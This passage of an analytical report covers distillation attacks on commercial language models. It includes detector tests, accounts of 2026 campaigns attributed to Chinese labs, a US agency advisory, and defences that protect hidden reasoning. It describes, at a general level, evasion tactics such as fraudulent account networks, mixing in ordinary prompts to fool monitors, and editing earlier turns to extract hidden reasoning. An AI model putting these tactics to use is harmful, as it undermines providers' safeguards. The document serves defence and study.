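The theorem has little direct bearing on photographs or text. In Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees, the inputs are strings of independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Karchmer extended covert learning to some distributions with independent but unbalanced features, though only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs. In a bank's records, age and income are related, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. An attack that sent independent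 random values would stand out immediately.

The result also does not rule out protecting a particular neural network. Networks can represent small decision trees, so under the theorem's conditions no observational defence can work for every network. But a provider only has to protect the network it has trained, which may be harder to learn than a small decision tree. An attack that is efficient in theory may also need too many queries to be practical.

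The theorem doesn't cover defences that don't analyse queries, such as identity checks and prices, or defences that alter the answers. However, Canetti and Karchmer also describe a second kind of algorithm, for a learner who has some correctly labelled random examples. If someone tampers with the answers, this learner either still obtains a good model or notices and stops. Altered answers could therefore prevent such an attacker from copying the model, but not trick the attacker into accepting a bad copy.

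A weaker form of covert learning is relevant to attackers with several accounts. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) divides the queries among k servers and limits only what k − 1 of them can learn by working together. If a provider never combined data from different accounts, each account would be like a separate server. The guarantee no longer applies once someone sees all the queries together, which gives the provider another reason to look for links between accounts.

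### Testing against attackers who adapt

Theory can't predict how well a detector will work on real photographs or prompts, so a provider has to rely on experiments. A test that uses only existing attacks measures how well the detector catches attackers who don't know about it. Real attackers can read the research, and they learn something about what the detector looks for each time the provider closes one of their accounts.

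*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a test should state how many queries the attacker can send, what data the attacker has and what the API allows. For example, some APIs let a customer write the beginning of the model's response, which gives an attacker more control. The paper tests antidistillation sampling under different assumptions and finds that the choice of assumptions can change the conclusion about whether it works. A test of a detector should also state how many accounts the attacker has and what each one costs. The evaluation of SEAT came close to this by measuring how many times more accounts an adaptive attacker needed.

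Khilar's experiments show that adapting an attack can greatly reduce detection. One adapted attack reduced the first monitor's detection rate from 80% to 31%. Against another version, the attacker lost five of 50 accounts and the rest went unnoticed. Mixing in ordinary prompts reduced detection from 85% to between 21% and 24%, so Khilar developed the method that compares the directions of accounts' deviations. That method caught 46% to 48% of the mixed campaigns on the data used to develop it.

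That version raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, but the windows came from only 24 different weeks, and windows from the same week share much of the same traffic. Khilar therefore treats the weeks as the independent cases, which means the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%.

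## Detection at commercial language-model providers

Khilar tested detectors on simulated campaigns because outsiders rarely see a real one. Companies that sell language models see real campaigns and can check payment details and sign-up records as well as prompts. In 2026, several of these companies described campaigns against their models, but they published few of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify most of the details.

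### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table summarises Anthropic's account of the three campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

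| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
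| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and who controlled them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its work across them to send more requests and avoid detection. Khilar uses timing to look for similar coordination.

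Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, the technical information sent with a prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its conclusions, but it hasn't published the metadata. It also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which gives it a political interest in how people interpret the campaigns.

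The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, less than half of the 1,500-prompt window that Liu and colleagues used to catch attacks mixed with harmless traffic. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. That would have given a detector plenty of data on each account, but Anthropic says that Moonshot's mixture of account types made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

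Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got round this through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. The mixing dilutes the attack, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, and means that some traffic on a fraudulent account comes from people who aren't training a model.

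### Why one prompt looked harmless

Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw repeatedly, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any company with sales figures to analyse might send such a prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

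The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes several common ways of distilling a model and notes that each also has benign uses. For example, a distiller may ask a strong model to grade answers and explain the grades, then train another model on the explanations. A software company may make the same request to evaluate its own chatbot. The two differ in what they do with the answers, which the provider can't see.

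Repetition alone is also weak evidence, because a company that processes 50,000 invoices will probably use one template for all of them. It has less reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts that appear to belong to different people. Coordination between accounts is therefore stronger evidence than the wording of any prompt.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows how fast a distiller can change its behaviour, but a quick switch would be a poor detection signal by itself because many honest customers also switch quickly.

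It is hard to tell from the number of exchanges how much the companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the campaigns, mostly MiniMax's, produced 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. One of the training sets for Olmo 3, an open model, had 20 billion tokens. Interconnects considers the campaigns' total large enough to improve a model meaningfully but calls quantity a crude measure, because adding another model's outputs to a training process takes work. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to at most 4 billion tokens.

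In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to KIberblick's German article *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), the company now accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million requests to Alibaba alone between May and July. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Part of the increase could reflect better detection, since a provider can count only the distillation it detects.

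### Four prompts per account

In February, OpenAI briefed the US Congress on distillation by DeepSeek. In September, it described a different campaign, which targeted its models' reasoning. These models write out their working before answering, and OpenAI hides this text because it can help others reproduce the models' abilities. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text in readable form, without breaking the encryption that protects it.

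CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) points out.

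At the peak, the average account sent four matching prompts in two days. A detector that waits for 50 queries from one account would have flagged almost no accounts. However, a request for hidden reasoning is more distinctive than a request for data analysis, so a provider can learn a lot from one such prompt and then search for the same pattern across all its accounts.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply.

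According to CyberScoop, experts at Google and other security firms say Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT on black or grey markets, then use them to send millions of requests.

### The US agencies' advice

Three US agencies took up the subject in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three actions:

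1. **Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks.** Warning signs include heavy use compared with the price of the subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large company.
2. **Subtly alter the answers** to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. **Share information** among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, to reveal campaigns that spread across several services.

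The warning signs in the first action are easy to check, but a start-up would also show them on the day it launches a popular app. They are therefore more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than which to ban.

The second action may alter answers in ways that skilled attackers notice but wrongly flagged customers do not. The agencies themselves report that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to find out whether a provider is tampering with the answers.

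The case for sharing information between providers is stronger. The agencies say that distillers divide their work among providers and resellers, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Some resellers also hide the metadata that Anthropic used to identify the companies behind campaigns against its models. One provider may see only a small, ordinary-looking part of the traffic, so a second provider's records could help more than a better detector would.

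The agencies' broader claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it, is less well supported. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much its model depends on that data. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was far from the only factor.

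The agencies' dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but not within the stated period. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't refute the general accusation, which agrees with the providers' accounts.

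### Protecting the reasoning text

Anthropic described its newer defences in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). They concentrate on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. The company combines four measures, which 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, sets out in more detail:

- **Restricted access.** Anthropic has made it harder to obtain the reasoning in readable form, and its older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
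- **A two-stage classifier.** This system looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%.
- **Bans.** The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.
- **Limits and charges.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, customers have also had to pay for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

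Preserved thinking, part of the first measure, affects how developers build software. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the developer's program sends them back with the next message so that the model can continue its work. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed.

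Anthropic first applied this rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse from new accounts. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it extended the rule to all accounts. On these and some smaller models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue with a new account after a ban, and protects honest customers whose conversations leak.

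OpenAI published a similar description in November, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check the requests and the answers. The company also looks for groups of connected accounts and closes thousands to tens of thousands of them each week.

OpenAI also tested how often an attacker could extract the reasoning, using six AI models as attackers. The models could see only what an outside customer sees, and they changed their approach based on the responses they got.

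| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a better test than replaying known attacks, because the attackers could adapt. The model and its defences both changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Even at a low success rate, some attempts in a large campaign can succeed. If attackers did as well as those in the test, about 32 of 16,000 attempts would succeed at a rate of 0.2%, compared with 8,640 at 54%.

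### What full reasoning adds to a student

Restricting the reasoning helps only if distillers learn much less without it. Anthropic compared students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries. According to 许, the students trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is probably too large to be due to the choice of test problems.

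The value of restricting access to the reasoning depends on the student's score before training, which 许's account does not include. If the student started at 60%, full reasoning improved its score by 20.4 points and summaries by 11.8, so the restriction removed about two fifths of the gain. If it started at 70%, the restriction removed more than four fifths of the gain. In either case, the student trained on summaries can still program well.

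OpenAI ran a comparable experiment in which student models learned from an Astra-class model that worked on programming and defensive security tasks. The students took two cybersecurity tests before and after a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The budget is the amount of output the students could use, measured in weighted tokens.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
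|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full reasoning did better in every comparison. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because the other student had learned to reason at length and used up its budget before finishing. The extra training reduced the advantage of full reasoning from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but increased it from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits the transfer of abilities, and it is still testing other student models and training methods.

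However, a student model can learn a lot from reasoning summaries and visible actions. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained a small open model on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries returned by its API. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 3% to 28%. A provider that hides the full reasoning therefore still has to detect distillers who collect only what every customer can see, and their requests look the most ordinary.

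### What a 90% reduction measures

The 10- to 100-fold reduction (90% to 99%) that Reuters reported refers specifically to reasoning tokens, and Anthropic bases it on early evidence. In its own short description of the report, Anthropic makes the broader claim that it reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. Cutting off a distiller's access to reasoning would count as a success by the first measure, even if the distiller continued to collect answers and distill from them.

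A provider also has to recognise distillation before it can count it. Suppose distillers really harvested an amount T₀ before the change and T₁ after it, and the provider recognised shares r₀ and r₁ of these amounts. Then:

reported reduction = 1 − (r₁ · T₁) / (r₀ · T₀)

If the provider recognises the same share of attack activity before and after introducing new defences, the percentage reduction it reports is correct, even if that share is small. But new defences give attackers a reason to hide better. Suppose the true amount of activity falls from 100 units to 40, while the recognised share falls from 80% to 10%. The provider sees a drop from 80 units to 4 and reports a 95% reduction, although the true reduction is 60%. Anthropic has been improving its detectors, and if it now recognises a larger share than before, the true reduction is greater than the reported one.

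A provider could narrow this uncertainty by letting an independent team run hidden distillation campaigns and count how many the provider's staff found. OpenAI's test with AI attackers comes closer to this than a count of detected theft does, but OpenAI ran the test itself and measured only whether an attacker could extract the model's reasoning.

Another limitation is that the measures were new when Anthropic published its figures on 12 October. The restriction on new accounts had been in place for six weeks, and the charges for blocked requests for less than three weeks. MiniMax took only a day to redirect its traffic to a new model, so distillers would probably respond to a new obstacle quickly, but they could take months to find a way round it.

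According to 许, Anthropic warns that distillers can also move to less protected models, and it published its methods partly to persuade other providers to adopt similar ones. The automatic switching that the US agencies describe would make such a move easy. A 99% reduction at one company could therefore coincide with a much smaller reduction across the industry. It would still help Anthropic, and it would also help the industry if the remaining models produced worse training data.

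### Costs for customers and providers

Some honest developers have to change their software because of preserved thinking. Programs often shorten a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, and they may insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Any of these changes can alter the text before a reasoning block and cause an error. Developers can drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only until the developer has updated the program, and offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools.

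OpenAI's customers face similar drawbacks. When a program edits earlier messages, the API discards the reasoning that followed, so the model may have to repeat it. 日本時事新聞 reports that this can raise the price, lengthen the wait and sometimes lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI now also requires companies that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval. This could make proxy networks harder to run, but it adds work for legitimate resellers.

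Detection systems also block some legitimate requests. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can disrupt AI agents, which can make hundreds of requests to finish one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, an agent that made 200 requests per task would be wrongly blocked at least once in about 18% of its tasks. Anthropic's rate is below 0.1%, and the errors probably cluster among customers whose work resembles extraction, so most customers should see fewer blocks than this estimate and some considerably more. Those customers also pay for the requests that Anthropic wrongly refuses. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no rate of wrongful blocks, so the two companies' systems cannot be compared on this point.

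Customers also can no longer see reasoning that they pay for. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that developers need this reasoning to supervise autonomous agents. He writes that it is not always reliable but is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices. A summary might preserve some of this warning, but it could also omit the unusual step that would have alerted the developer.

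Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing their traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. That is several times Interconnects' estimate for the February campaigns. Anthropic acknowledges that providers often have an incentive to do nothing, since they then save the expense of defence and keep the income.

False accusations are harder to measure. In November, an anonymous person wrote on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster suspected that automated tests of the company's software had prompted the accusation. KIberblick stresses that nobody has verified the story, that the poster did not publish Anthropic's message, and that Anthropic had not commented by 26 November.

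The suggested cause is possible, since standard tests also set off Khilar's detector. Commenters on the forum suggested instead that someone had stolen the company's API key, the password its programs use to reach the model. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's September report describes a market for such keys, most of which come from legitimate customers who accidentally published them. In one hacking case in that report, intruders used a stolen key for about three weeks. If distillers also used stolen keys, a provider could correctly detect distillation and still ban an innocent customer.
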